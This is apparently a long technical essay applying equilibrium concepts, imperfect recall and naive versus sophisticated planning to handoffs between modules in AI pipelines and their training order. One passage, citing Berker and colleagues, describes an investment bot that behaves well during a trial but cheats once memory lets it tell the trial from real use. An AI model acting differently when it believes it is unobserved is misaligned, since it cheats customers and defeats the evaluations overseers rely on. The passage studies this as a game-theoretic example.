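In Lambert and colleagues' hierarchy of the main concepts, every perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is an agent equilibrium, but none of the converses holds. Two of their counterexamples have the same tree and differ only in the number of players. Both are the two-module pipeline with a top payoff of 2 instead of 3.

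| Equilibrium concept | Changes it tests | "Finish, act badly", one player | "Finish, act badly", two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One action, judged from the start | Survives | Survives |
| Nash | One player's whole plan, judged from the start | Ruled out | Survives |
| Subgame-perfect | One player's plan within any subgame | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Sequential | One player's remaining plan at any information set | Ruled out | Ruled out |
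| Trembling-hand perfect | One player's plan while everyone trembles | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough when a single player makes both decisions, but two separately tuned modules need one of the stricter concepts, even though their payoffs are identical.

The gap between sequential and perfect equilibrium matters less here. Blume and Zame showed in 1994 that the two coincide in generic games, meaning for all but exceptional payoffs. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, extend the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium. The exceptions involve ties. If B's success were worth 1 instead of 3, A would earn 1 either by finishing or by handing off to a flawless B. "Hand off, act well" would then be sequential but not perfect, because any chance of a slip by B makes finishing better.

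Hammond and colleagues describe a similar case with two warehouse robots that have different payoffs. The first robot can move fast or slowly, and the second patrols only when the first moves fast. The first robot then averages 2 at either speed. If the second robot occasionally makes a mistake, the first averages slightly more than 2 by moving fast and slightly less by moving slowly, so moving slowly is subgame-perfect but not trembling-hand perfect.

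### Training backwards

Backward induction also gives a training order, in which developers first train B on tasks sent to it directly, then hold it fixed and train A. Because every training task reaches B, its slope is 3 instead of 3*p*, and *q* rises from 0.1 to 1 in 0.3 units of training time. A's slope is then 2, so *p* rises from 0.2 to 1 in another 0.4 units. When both modules train together from *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, gradient ascent gets stuck at a point where A never hands off.

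Reinforcement-learning researchers have used this order since Bagnell and colleagues proposed policy search by dynamic programming, or PSDP, in 2003. As *Structure Matters* (2024) describes it, the algorithm finds the rule for the last step that performs best on average over a chosen distribution of states. It then keeps that rule fixed while it finds the best rule for the step before, and so on back to the first.

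*Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) does the same with gradients. It compares training all steps at once with training them backwards in time, for softmax policies with separate parameters for each state, and obtains better convergence bounds for the backward order. This agrees with how softmax policies behave in the pipeline, where simultaneous training eventually escapes but can take thousands of time units.

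*ProST* (2025) fine-tunes a team of small language models on recorded runs by larger ones, but adds the subtasks in their natural order instead of starting with the last, because later subtasks often depend on the outputs of earlier ones. The trap does not arise here because the recordings give every module examples, whether or not an earlier module would have handed anything over. The order still affects how easily the models learn.

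### Starting episodes at the later module

Developers can also let the modules learn together but start some training episodes at B's decision point. If half the episodes start there, B's slope is 1.5 + 1.5*p*, which stays positive even when A never hands off. A starts to hand off more once *q* passes one third.

Researchers measure this kind of coverage with the distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a good policy visits a state and how often training does. If every episode starts at A, the ratio for B is 1/*p*, which grows without limit as A stops handing off. If half the episodes start at B, the ratio never exceeds 2. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that when the training distribution is uniform over states, the coefficient is at most the number of states.

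*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows what can happen without such coverage. Its example is a chain of states with a single starting state and the reward at the far end. Even exactly computed gradients almost vanish there while the policy is still poor. A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could do better.

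*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent test of training the last module first. It trains a single language-model agent on long tasks, so the "later modules" are the later steps of one model. Training starts near the end of a recorded successful run, and the starting point moves back a few steps each time the agent succeeds reliably. The method also separates credit for earlier and later steps. The agent makes several attempts to finish from each intermediate state. Their average result determines the credit for the steps that led to that state, while the attempts themselves are compared only with one another. The training signal for later steps therefore does not shrink when earlier steps rarely lead to them.

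Du and colleagues' method, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded on 90.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 80.2% of shopping tasks in WebShop. GRPO, a standard method that trains from the start of each task, reached 72.8% and 56.8%. This is only modest evidence for the backward order itself. An earlier method by Zhang and Yang also moves the starting point backwards along recorded runs, and it reached 83.0% and 61.0%. GiGPO, which doesn't move the starting point, did better, with 86.7% and 65.0%. Du and colleagues also took the baseline figures from earlier papers and tested their own method on a single trained checkpoint, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs.

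### Knowing what the later module will receive

Training backwards and starting episodes at B both require developers to know in advance which states B will receive. In the example with two kinds of task, suppose they train B mostly on kind Y. B learns method y, handing off is worth 0.6, and a well-trained A does not hand off, so the trap returns even though B was trained. Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition is a sensible guide to choosing the training states, which should have the frequencies that the earlier modules would produce, even if only by accident.

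*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which PSDP also fails because of rare states. At the last step, the choice of action matters in only one state, which the training distribution seldom includes. Averaged over all states, the benefit of choosing correctly is no larger than the learner's statistical error, so the learner can choose the wrong action. The step before is then trained with a flawed successor, and it goes wrong in its own rare states for the same reason. This repeats at each earlier step until the policy takes the same action in every state at every step.

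Some algorithms therefore construct the coverage first. The version of PSDP in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023) requires a "policy cover" for every step, a set of policies that together reach that step's states often enough to learn from. For a pipeline, this would mean building several first modules solely to produce varied handoffs.

Recorded runs are an easier source, but a pipeline that never hands off produces no examples of successful handoffs, so they must come from people or another system. The recordings also go out of date if B's input includes a message written by A, because training A after B changes what B reads. Du and colleagues face the same problem when their agent strays from the recorded runs, so they add a forward stage. The agent starts from the beginning, takes a growing number of its own steps, and practises finishing from wherever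 it ends up. The equivalent for a pipeline would be to retrain B on A's real handoffs once A has learned to make them.

### Forcing a minimum handoff rate

A floor on the handoff rate gives B real handoffs from the beginning. It is Selten's tremble turned into a training rule. Take the pipeline that got stuck at *p* = 0 and *q* of about 0.21, and force A to hand off at least 5% of its tasks. B's slope becomes 0.15, and *q* passes one third in about 0.8 time units. From then on A raises *p* without being forced, and about 1.3 units later both probabilities reach 1. The price is small, since the payoff drops from 1 to about 0.98 when the floor comes in. Developers can remove it once *q* is safely above one third. (A temporary bonus for delegating would act through A's payoff instead, and a bonus of 0.4 per handoff would be enough at this point.)

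Floors work much less well in long chains. Suppose each of the first four modules in a chain of five can either finish the task and earn 1 or hand it off, and the last module earns 3 or 0. If the first four hand off only at a floor rate of 0.05, a task reaches the last module with probability 0.05⁴, or about 6 times in a million. Developers would have to run the pipeline 160 million times to give that module a thousand tasks. Getting 5% of tasks to the last module would take a floor of about 47% at every handoff, which would leave the early modules little control over which tasks they pass on.

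The calculations below compare how long the last module's *q* takes to rise from 0.21 to one third when no earlier module hands off voluntarily.

| Method | Two modules | Five modules | What the developers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the last module alone, first | 0.04 | 0.04 | The states it will receive |
| Start an equal share of episodes at each module | 0.08 | 0.2 | The states each module will receive |
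| Floor of 0.05 on every handoff | 0.8 | 6,400 | Enough runs for forced handoffs to reach the end |

A floor is therefore a reasonable choice for a router with one model behind it, where it requires no recorded states and reduces the payoff by about 2%. In a chain of five modules, developers need some way to give tasks directly to the last module, even if their first guess at those tasks is rough. They can then run episodes that start at the fourth module, with a floor on the final handoff alone, and replace the guesses with real handoffs. The last module receives one in twenty of the tasks in those episodes, however many modules come before it.

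## When later modules do not know what earlier ones knew

Developers often give each module its own context, meaning the text it can read when it acts. An orchestrator may read a long conversation, choose an approach and then pass a sub-agent only two sentences. If the two modules count as one player, that player has what game theorists call imperfect recall, because it knew something at its first decision that it no longer knows at its second.

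Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall through a player's experience, which is the sequence of information sets the player has passed through and the actions it took there. An information set is a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart. A player has perfect recall if its experience is the same at every decision point within an information set. A sub-agent breaks this condition whenever two different conversations would lead the orchestrator to send it the same two-sentence message.

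*Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that designers often have reasons to make AI systems forget. Parts of a distributed system may have to act before they receive information from each other, and a system may have to delete what it learned about a person to protect their privacy. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em forgot unimportant parts of the past, which let them model the present in more detail.

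Subgame perfection has few subgames to apply to when modules have separate contexts. Whenever B cannot tell apart different actions or observations by A, no subgame can start at B's move, as in the earlier example with two kinds of task.

### Two modules that must use the same convention

In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice when making the second. The payoffs used here, taken from a game of the same form in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, are 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for choosing different directions.

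Suppose module A in a pipeline writes a list of numbers without units, and module B builds something from them. A can write the numbers in inches (L) or millimetres (R), and B can read them as inches (l) or millimetres (r). Millimetres give a more precise result.

| | B reads inches (l) | B reads millimetres (r) |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes inches (L)** | 1 | 0 |
| **A writes millimetres (R)** | 0 | 2 |

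The pair (R, r) is best, but (L, l) is also an agent equilibrium, because either module would lower the payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone. If B cannot see A's choice, the two modules are in effect choosing at the same time, so the game is the same as the simultaneous game of Zhang and colleagues. Each module should therefore use millimetres only if the other does so more than a third of the time.

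This trap is harder to remove than "finish, act badly". B runs on every task and is right to read inches, because A writes inches. If developers force A to write millimetres 5% of the time, B earns 0.95 by reading inches and 0.1 by reading millimetres, so it keeps reading inches. Training B first on A's current output also teaches it to read inches. B learns to read millimetres only if more than a third of its training lists are in millimetres.

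The same problem can stop handoffs altogether. Suppose A can also finish the task itself for 1.5. If B reads inches, A can get at most 1 by handing off, so it keeps every task and B never runs. Trembles do not reliably rule this out. If nine in ten of A's accidental handoffs are in inches, B gets 0.9 on average by reading inches and 0.2 by reading millimetres, so it keeps reading inches. The odds B faces here depend on A's slips, not on the tasks as in the earlier example with two kinds of task, and neither Selten's definition nor Kreps and Wilson's specifies which slips are more likely. Developers who force some handoffs therefore also need to control what A sends. If half the forced handoffs are in millimetres, B gets 1 by reading millimetres and 0.5 by reading inches. B then switches to millimetres, and A gains by handing off.

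### When the handoff itself carries information

In the units example, B has lost track of something A did. B can also lack something A observed. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) gives an example, adapted here to this report's terms and without its opening move. Two kinds of task, X and Y, are equally common. A sees which kind it has and can either finish the task and earn 2 or hand it off to B. B does not see the kind, and earns 5 by using method x on kind X, 6 by using method y on kind Y, and nothing otherwise.

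The best plan, which averages 4, is for A to finish the X tasks and hand off the Y tasks, and for B always to use y. B never sees which kind of task it has, but under this plan it receives only Y tasks. The reverse plan, in which A hands off only the X tasks and B always uses x, is also an agent equilibrium, but it averages 3.5.

Under the best plan, A refuses half the tasks, even though B could earn 5 on each of them if it could identify them. More training would not help B, because it already makes the best use of the information it has.

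When an X task arrives, it would be better for A to hand it off if B then used x. Under the usual definition, a plan is time-consistent if the player never comes to prefer a different plan for the rest of the game. No plan in this example meets that definition, because under it the player can revise B's action along with A's. Battigalli objects that A cannot change what B does when B cannot observe that the plan has changed. B would take the handoff as a sign that the task is of kind Y.

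Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to tell it whether to fire. In the pipeline, handing off a one-bit order ("use x" or "use y") raises the average from 4 to 5.5, with no need for a transcript or even a description of the task.

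### Copies that do not know their position

A single module can also occupy several positions in a pipeline. Piccione and Rubinstein coined the term "absentmindedness" for a player who may meet the same information set twice in one run. In their example, a driver leaves a bar at midnight and has to take the second exit to get home (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one.

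A pipeline has the same structure if it calls one reviewing module at two stages, with the same prompt and no record of earlier calls. At each stage, the module can release a document or pass it on. Releasing it at the first stage scores 0 because an essential check has not run yet. Releasing it at the second scores 4, and passing it on both times sends it to a fallback that scores 1.

If the module releases with probability *x* at each call, the expected payoff is

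*U*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 + 2*x* − 3*x*².

The module's expected payoff is highest at *x* = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Always passing on earns 1 and always releasing earns 0, so the module does best by randomising between the two. Isbell proved in 1957 that a single player can gain from randomising only in problems with absentmindedness.

The plan looks worse from inside a call. Every run has a first call and two thirds of runs have a second, so the module should think it is at the first with probability 3/5. If it now chooses a release probability *y* for this call and any later one, it expects

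(3/5)(1 + 2*y* − 3*y*²) + (2/5)(1 + 3*y*),

which is highest at *y* = 2/3. It would therefore like to double its release probability, although its goal is the same and it has learned nothing it did not expect. The only time-consistent plan is to release with probability 5/9. At that rate 9 in 13 calls are first calls, and repeating the calculation gives 5/9 again. Measured from the start of the run, this plan earns only about 1.19.

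The conflict arises because a run that reaches the second stage contains two calls, so an average over calls counts its payoff twice. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows a similar shift for a passenger who makes no driving decisions. His car leaves the road at each of two identical exits with probability one half, so it passes both on a quarter of trips. When he is at an exit, however, he should put the probability of passing both at one third. A developer who averages a pipeline's success rate over calls instead of runs would get a similar discrepancy.

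### Does one call control the others?

Piccione and Rubinstein's "modified multiselves" approach removes the inconsistency by letting each call choose only its own action. If the other call releases with probability 1/3, releasing now earns (2/5) × 4 = 8/5 on average. Passing on earns an average of 2 at the first stage and 1 at the second, for an overall average of (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5. The two actions earn the same, so the module would gain nothing by departing from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test, though some plans that pass are not optimal.

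According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues defend this as the only correct reading. A driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there, and he can coordinate his actions only before he sets out. Gilboa (1997) goes further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, arguing that no tree should have a path that passes through the same information set twice. His version replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first.

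Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would see the drive that way. They also ask why a driver should believe that changing his action now has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances. That question matters more for software than for drivers, because two calls to the same weights with the same prompt have the same action probabilities.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* allows for both causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a change affects only the present call, as before. Under evidential decision theory, it is also evidence that every other call at that information set changes too. If the module measures the gain from before the start of the run, 1/3 is acceptable under both theories in the driver's problem. Treating the choice as common to all calls, as evidential decision theory does, conflicts with the plan only when the module also averages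 over calls.

The two views differ in a longer version from the same paper, where the module earns 6 if it passes the document on twice and releases it at the third call, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the module always releases the document when called, so its copies never hand off to each other. Passing the document on at just one call doesn't help, because the next call still releases it too early. This plan is therefore an equilibrium under causal decision theory. It is not an equilibrium under evidential decision theory, because changing the decision at every call does help. Passing the document on with probability 2/3 at each call earns 8/9 on average. Gradient training stalls at the original plan only if the probability of passing on is exactly zero. At any positive probability below 2/3, training increases it.

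### The cost of finding the best joint plan

Developers can avoid the dispute by choosing the whole plan before the run, but the best plan may be hard to find. Suppose an orchestrator receives a condition such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". It calls a separate module to set each switch, and each module receives only its switch's number. The orchestrator may receive any condition from a long list, so the pipeline always succeeds only if one set of switch positions satisfies every condition on the list. Finding such positions is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, whereas the task would be trivial if the modules could read the condition.

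*Imperfect-Recall Games* compares how hard it is to find the best plan with how hard it is to find weaker equilibria. These are its single-player results, including earlier results it collects.

| Task | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an equilibrium under evidential decision theory | Polynomial time, if the number of actions per information set is fixed | PLS-complete, under the same condition |
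| Find an equilibrium under causal decision theory | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS contains problems that a search can solve by making improvements until none is left, though this may take very many steps. The first task stays hard even if the answer may be off by a fixed amount less than an eighth of the payoff range. When each module acts at most once per run, the two weaker kinds of equilibrium are the same, and the equilibrium that is easy to find may be the plan in which both modules use inches.

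### What restoring memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player gains from remembering everything it once knew. Its "value of recall" is the payoff with that memory divided by the payoff without it, and it excludes gains from facts the player never had. In one example, the best payoff rises from 2/3 to 3/2 with memory, and to 2 if the player also learns the result of a random draw it had never seen.

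For a single player with no random events and no absentmindedness, they prove that memory adds nothing to the best payoff, so in the units example a B that remembers A's choice can still earn at most 2. Memory does change the kind of trap, because B can now respond to each unit separately. The bad equilibrium then exists only if B would misread millimetres, which it never receives. Training B first on both units corrects this, as it does in the original two-module example.

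Random events make memory valuable. If a single draw has *n* possible results, memory can multiply the best payoff by at most *n*. Berker and colleagues show that the gain can reach this limit. In their example, a player sees one of *n* equally likely signs and must copy it twice, but forgets it before the second copy. She succeeds once in *n* tries on average, while with memory she would always succeed. In the example with kinds X and Y, the limit is 2, and memory raises the payoff from 4 to 5.5, a factor of about 1.4.

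Absentmindedness can lower the payoff even more. A player who must go left *n*/2 times and then right *n*/2 times, with no memory of earlier moves, can do no better than toss a coin each time. With ten moves, he succeeds about once in a thousand runs. For the reviewing module, absentmindedness can reduce the payoff by at most a factor of 4. Information about its position would raise the module's payoff from 4/3 to 4, a factor of 3. When a problem has both random events and absentmindedness, the two bounds multiply.

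Memory can also do harm. In Berker and colleagues' first example, a customer tests an investment bot and then decides whether to trust it with her money. If the bot cannot tell the trial from the real investment, it behaves well in both, because it might be caught cheating in the trial. If it gains memory, it behaves well in the trial and cheats afterwards. The customer expects this and leaves, so both end up worse off. That example depends on a conflict of interest, but they also construct a single-player example in which memory adds a bad equilibrium.

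In a pipeline with invented payoffs, module A can give module B a whole task or a small part of one, and B can be thorough or hasty. Thorough work earns 1 on a whole task and 0.1 on a part, and hasty work earns nothing. If B cannot tell whole tasks from parts, learning to be thorough on parts also makes it thorough on whole tasks, so A gains by handing over whole tasks. If memory lets B tell them apart, practice on parts may no longer improve its work on whole tasks. B may then be hasty on the whole tasks it never gets, and A keeps sending parts for 0.1. A neural network usually carries some habits across inputs, so the harm would probably be smaller in practice.

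The player could always ignore what it remembers, so memory never lowers the best possible payoff. Berker and colleagues show that full memory cannot lower the worst equilibrium payoff either, if the equilibrium concept also tests decisions that play could have reached. Partial memory can still add a bad equilibrium under this stricter concept. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board likewise finds that a driver with more information may do worse than one with less.

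### Matching the remedy to the missing information

The table gives the payoffs for the three main examples under different designs. It leaves out two unstable equilibria in which both modules randomise.

| Design | Units | Kinds X and Y | Copies at two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules tuned one at a time | 1 or 2 | 3.5 or 4 | 1.33 |
| Joint policy chosen in advance | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Joint policy and a common random signal | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
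| Joint policy and a one-bit message, or shared memory | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |

A joint policy removes the inferior equilibria, because whoever chooses it can change both modules' actions together. As Battigalli notes, a plan also coordinates what the player expects at different information sets. But a joint policy does not give B the information about which kind of task it has. Both sides of the dispute over the absent-minded driver accept such a policy. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and Aumann and colleagues conclude that "one should do what one planned to do".

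A can supply the missing information in a message, if B understands it. In each example, one bit is enough to specify the unit, the method to use, or whether the document has already passed one review. However, the meaning of a message is itself a convention. If A's labels are meaningless and B ignores them, neither module gains by changing only its own behaviour. Language models already share a language, so a label such as "all lengths in millimetres" is safer than a code the modules have to learn together.

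With shared memory, developers don't have to decide what B needs to know. But shared memory also divides B's experience among more situations, some of which may never arise in training. Berker and colleagues prove that when developers can add only a few distinctions, finding the most valuable ones is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best payoff of any single-player game.

A common random signal does little for modules that share a payoff and face no opponent, because a mixture of plans cannot beat the best plan in it, but it helps against an adversary. In a penalty shoot-out from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a forgetful shooter picks a side twice and can score only if both picks agree. Using one coin flip for both picks, the shooter scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does, compared with a quarter of the time using a separate flip for each. Without such a signal, games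 like this may have no Nash equilibrium, although Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which each decision is optimal by itself always exists.

For the reviewing module, a common signal can even lower the average score. If both calls use the same random seed, they always make the same choice, and the pipeline can never score the 4. Its average is then at most 1, compared with 4/3 when the calls draw separately. Giving the calls different names raises the average, even if they run in random order and have no information about their positions. One can always release and the other always pass on, as in an equilibrium of Gilboa's two-agent game. The pipeline then scores 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.

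## Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning when modules are credited differently

The modules in the examples so far shared one payoff, but the way developers score modules can also prevent handoffs. Suppose each module gets full credit for a task it finishes and half credit for a task that a later module finishes. All the modules still gain from good results, but each gives extra weight to its own. Even competent modules that predict each other perfectly may then fail to hand off.

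A person who overvalues the present is in the same position, because each of her successive selves gives extra weight to its own moment. What happens to her depends on how she expects her later selves to behave. As before, the calculations for modules are not published findings.

### From Strotz to McClennen

Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for a consumer who never notices that he abandons his plans. Each day the spendthrift makes the best plan for the rest of the period, carries out its first step and replaces it the next day. Strotz used "consistent planning" to mean choosing only among plans that one will carry out. In 1968 Robert Pollak separated the two cases more sharply, and economists now call them naive and sophisticated planning. A naive planner assumes that later selves or modules will follow its present plan, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what they will do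 and chooses its best response.

Peter Hammond illustrated the distinction in a 1976 study of changing tastes with the example of a potential addict. This person would most like to try a drug and then stop, but once he has tried it he will want to go on. He becomes addicted if he is naive and never starts if he is sophisticated.

Edward McClennen described another option, resolute planning, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute planner carries out an earlier plan even when it would now prefer to depart from it. McClennen argued that the standard theory of rational choice should make room for this, because people can coordinate with their later selves by adopting a plan and keeping to it. He also pointed out that Strotz's mathematics mostly covers the special case of an agent that overvalues the near future.

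That special case is the one that matters for modules with extra credit for their own work. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, used it to compare naive and sophisticated planners directly. Earlier economists had mostly assumed one kind of planner or the other without defending the choice. In the simplest version of the model, a person in period *t* maximises

*u*ₜ + β(*u*ₜ₊₁ + *u*ₜ₊₂ + ...),

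where *u* is her satisfaction in each period and β is the weight she gives to every later period. If β is below 1, she is present-biased. Suppose β is one half and she must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February both dates are in the future, so she compares 3.5 with 4 and chooses 1 April. When 1 April comes, she compares 7 with 4 and puts the work off.

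### Four modules with growing rewards

In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, and β is one half. In the pipeline version, a task is worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 if it is finished at module 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively. Each module counts the full value if it finishes the task itself and half the value if a later module does. Module 4 has to finish any task that reaches it.

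| Module holding the task | Own finish | Handing off, if naive | Handing off, if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (module 4 finishes) | 2.5 (module 2 finishes) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (module 4 finishes) | 4 (module 3 finishes) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (module 4 finishes) | 6.5 (module 4 finishes) |

In the naive chain, modules 1 and 2 hand off the task because they plan on module 4 finishing it. Module 3 then keeps the task, since 8 is more than 6.5, and the result is worth 8.

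In the sophisticated chain, module 2 predicts that module 3 would keep the task. Handing off is therefore worth only 4 to module 2, so it would finish for 5. Module 1 predicts this, so for it handing off is worth 2.5 and finishing is worth 3. It keeps the task, and the result is worth 3. A resolute chain follows the plan that scores highest for module 1, which is to let module 4 finish, and gets 13. This plan requires module 3 to hand off even though it would score more by finishing.

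Module 4 finishing has a value of 6.5 for module 1, and module 3 finishing has a value of 4, but module 3 ranks these outcomes in the opposite order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls it a preference reversal when a person switches like this as the smaller reward gets close.

The result falls to 3 only when both modules are sophisticated. If only module 1 is sophisticated, it foresees that a naive module 2 will pass the task to module 3. That outcome is worth 4 to module 1, so it hands off the task and the result is still worth 8. If only module 2 is sophisticated, it keeps the task for a value of 5.

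A naive pipeline can therefore get worse by learning from its own records. At first its results are worth 8. Once module 2 has seen enough tasks end at module 3, it starts finishing them itself, and the results drop to 5. Module 1 then learns that tasks end at module 2 and begins to keep them, so the results drop to 3, even though both modules have corrected a false belief.

A single decision maker does not have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision. The theorem does not carry over to a chain whose modules count results differently. Module 1 scores 3 with accurate beliefs, down from the 4 it scored when every module's beliefs were wrong.

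The outcome is also very sensitive to the weight modules give to later finishes. A sophisticated chain still stops at module 1 if that weight is 0.6, but it stops at module 2 if the weight is 0.61 and continues to module 4 if it is 0.62. The naive chain is less sensitive and stops at module 3 for any weight from 0.39 to 0.61.

### The same numbers as costs

Now suppose that finishing takes effort from the module that does it, while the benefit is the same whichever module finishes. For example, every task might need one tedious check, which gets harder as more work depends on the unchecked part. The check takes 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of effort at modules 1 to 4, and each module counts its own effort in full and a later module's at half. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's version, a person has to miss one of the four films to write a report for work.

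Naive module 1 expects module 2 to do the check. It counts that cost as 2.5, which is less than its own cost of 3, so it passes the task on. Module 2 expects module 3 to do the check and passes the task on because it counts that cost as 4, which is less than its own cost of 5. Module 3 also passes the task on, because it compares 6.5 with its own cost of 8. Module 4 then does the check at a cost of 13.

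In the sophisticated chain, module 2 predicts that module 3 would leave the check to module 4. That would count as 6.5, compared with 5 if module 2 does the check itself, so module 2 does it. Module 1 can rely on this, so it passes the task on.

A resolute chain's behaviour depends on who made the plan. The plan that module 1 ranks highest has module 2 do the check, at a cost of 5. A developer who weighs all costs equally before the run would give the check to module 1, at a cost of 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin also weigh costs equally, judging outcomes from an imaginary period before the first choice.

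| Planning | Growing rewards | Growing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Module 3, worth 8 | Module 4, cost 13 |
| Sophisticated | Module 1, worth 3 | Module 2, cost 5 |
| Resolute, with a plan made before the run | Module 4, worth 13 | Module 1, cost 3 |

Sophistication therefore does harm when finishing early brings a reward and helps when it brings a penalty. In both chains, sophistication makes the pipeline finish sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when there is a single activity to do, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. The sophisticated person is rightly pessimistic about what will happen if she waits, so waiting never looks better to her than it does to a naive one. This pessimism corrects a tendency to put things off but worsens a tendency to take a reward too early.

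### A small bias in a long chain

A weight of one half is a strong bias, but a weak bias can do as much damage if the chain is long enough. Suppose a chain has thirty modules and later finishes get a weight of 0.9. Finishing at module 1 is worth 1, and finishing at each later module is worth 10% more than finishing at the one before, so finishing at module 30 is worth about 15.9.

If module 29 has the task, it keeps the task because it values handing off at only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times its own result. Module 28 predicts this and makes the same comparison, and so on back to module 1. The sophisticated chain therefore finishes at module 1 with a payoff of 1. In the naive chain, every module before the 29th hands off, and the result is worth about 14.4.

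When costs grow at the same rate, the naive chain passes the task all the way to module 30, at a cost of 15.9 instead of 1, because each module calculates that leaving the work to the next saves 1%. In the sophisticated chain, module 28 predicts that module 29 would pass the task to module 30. Leaving the work for two steps counts as 0.9 × 1.21, or about 1.09, times the cost of doing it now, so module 28 would do it. Working backwards, every even-numbered module would do the task and every odd-numbered one would pass it on. Module 1 therefore passes the task to module 2, which does it at a cost of 1.1.

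O'Donoghue and Rabin prove the general version. If no reward or cost can exceed some limit *X*, a sophisticated person facing immediate costs loses at most (1 − β)/β times *X*, which approaches zero as β approaches 1. A naive person can lose almost 2*X* however weak the bias. With immediate rewards, these results are reversed. The harm comes from repetition, as naive people put off the same job again and again, each time expecting it to be the last delay, and sophisticated people give in early because they know they would give in later.

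### Where the simple rule fails

The rule about rewards and costs has exceptions. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's cases, a person has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and misses that day's sports event to do it. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the events are worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is the best day, with a net value of 10. With β at one half, she knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, for a net value of 9. A naive person writes it on Sunday, for 5. The sophisticated planner acts too soon even though the costs are immediate. A first module could sensibly refuse to hand off for the same reason, because it correctly expects the second one to delay.

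Another of their cases has immediate rewards of 0, 5 and 1 over three periods, with delayed costs of 1, 8 and 0. Finishing the task gives a net loss of 1 at module 1, a net loss of 3 at module 2 and a net gain of 1 at module 3. Module 2 counts its reward in full but its cost at half, so it would take the task if module 1 handed off. A sophisticated module 1 predicts this and finishes the task at a loss of 1, even though module 3 could have finished it at a gain. A naive module 1 hands off, module 2 takes the task, and the pipeline loses 3. Sophistication therefore does less harm than naivety in this case, even though the rewards are immediate.

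Whether naive or sophisticated planning does better also depends on the amount of work. Suppose three modules could earn 6, 11 and 21 for doing one part of a job, and no module can do more than one part. If the job has a single part, a sophisticated chain stops at module 1 for 6, while a naive one stops at module 2 for 11. Now suppose the job has two parts, and both must be done by the end. A sophisticated module 1 predicts that if it does a part now, module 2 will do the other, but if it waits, modules 2 and 3 must do one each. It waits, and the total is 32. A naive module 1 does a part immediately because it predicts that module 3 will do the other, but module 2 does it instead, and the total is only 17. Waiting guarantees module 3 a part only in the two-part job, because module 2 can't finish that job alone.

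Savings vary in a similar way. O'Donoghue and Rabin draw on Pollak's finding that naive and sophisticated people save the same amount if their utility is logarithmic. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility, sophisticated people save more than naive people, and if it falls more slowly, they save less.

### When refusal is subgame perfect

When modules share a payoff and have full information, subgame perfection rules out "finish, act badly". In the four-module chain, it selects the refusal. The sophisticated column of the first table gives the result of backward induction, and because no module is ever indifferent, "every module finishes" is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

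The training methods that fixed the two-module pipeline therefore cause the failure to hand off here. If developers train the last module first, module 4 learns to earn 13. Module 3 then learns to keep its tasks, module 2 does the same, and module 1 ends up keeping everything. Starting training episodes at the later modules has the same result, because it gives those modules more practice at keeping tasks.

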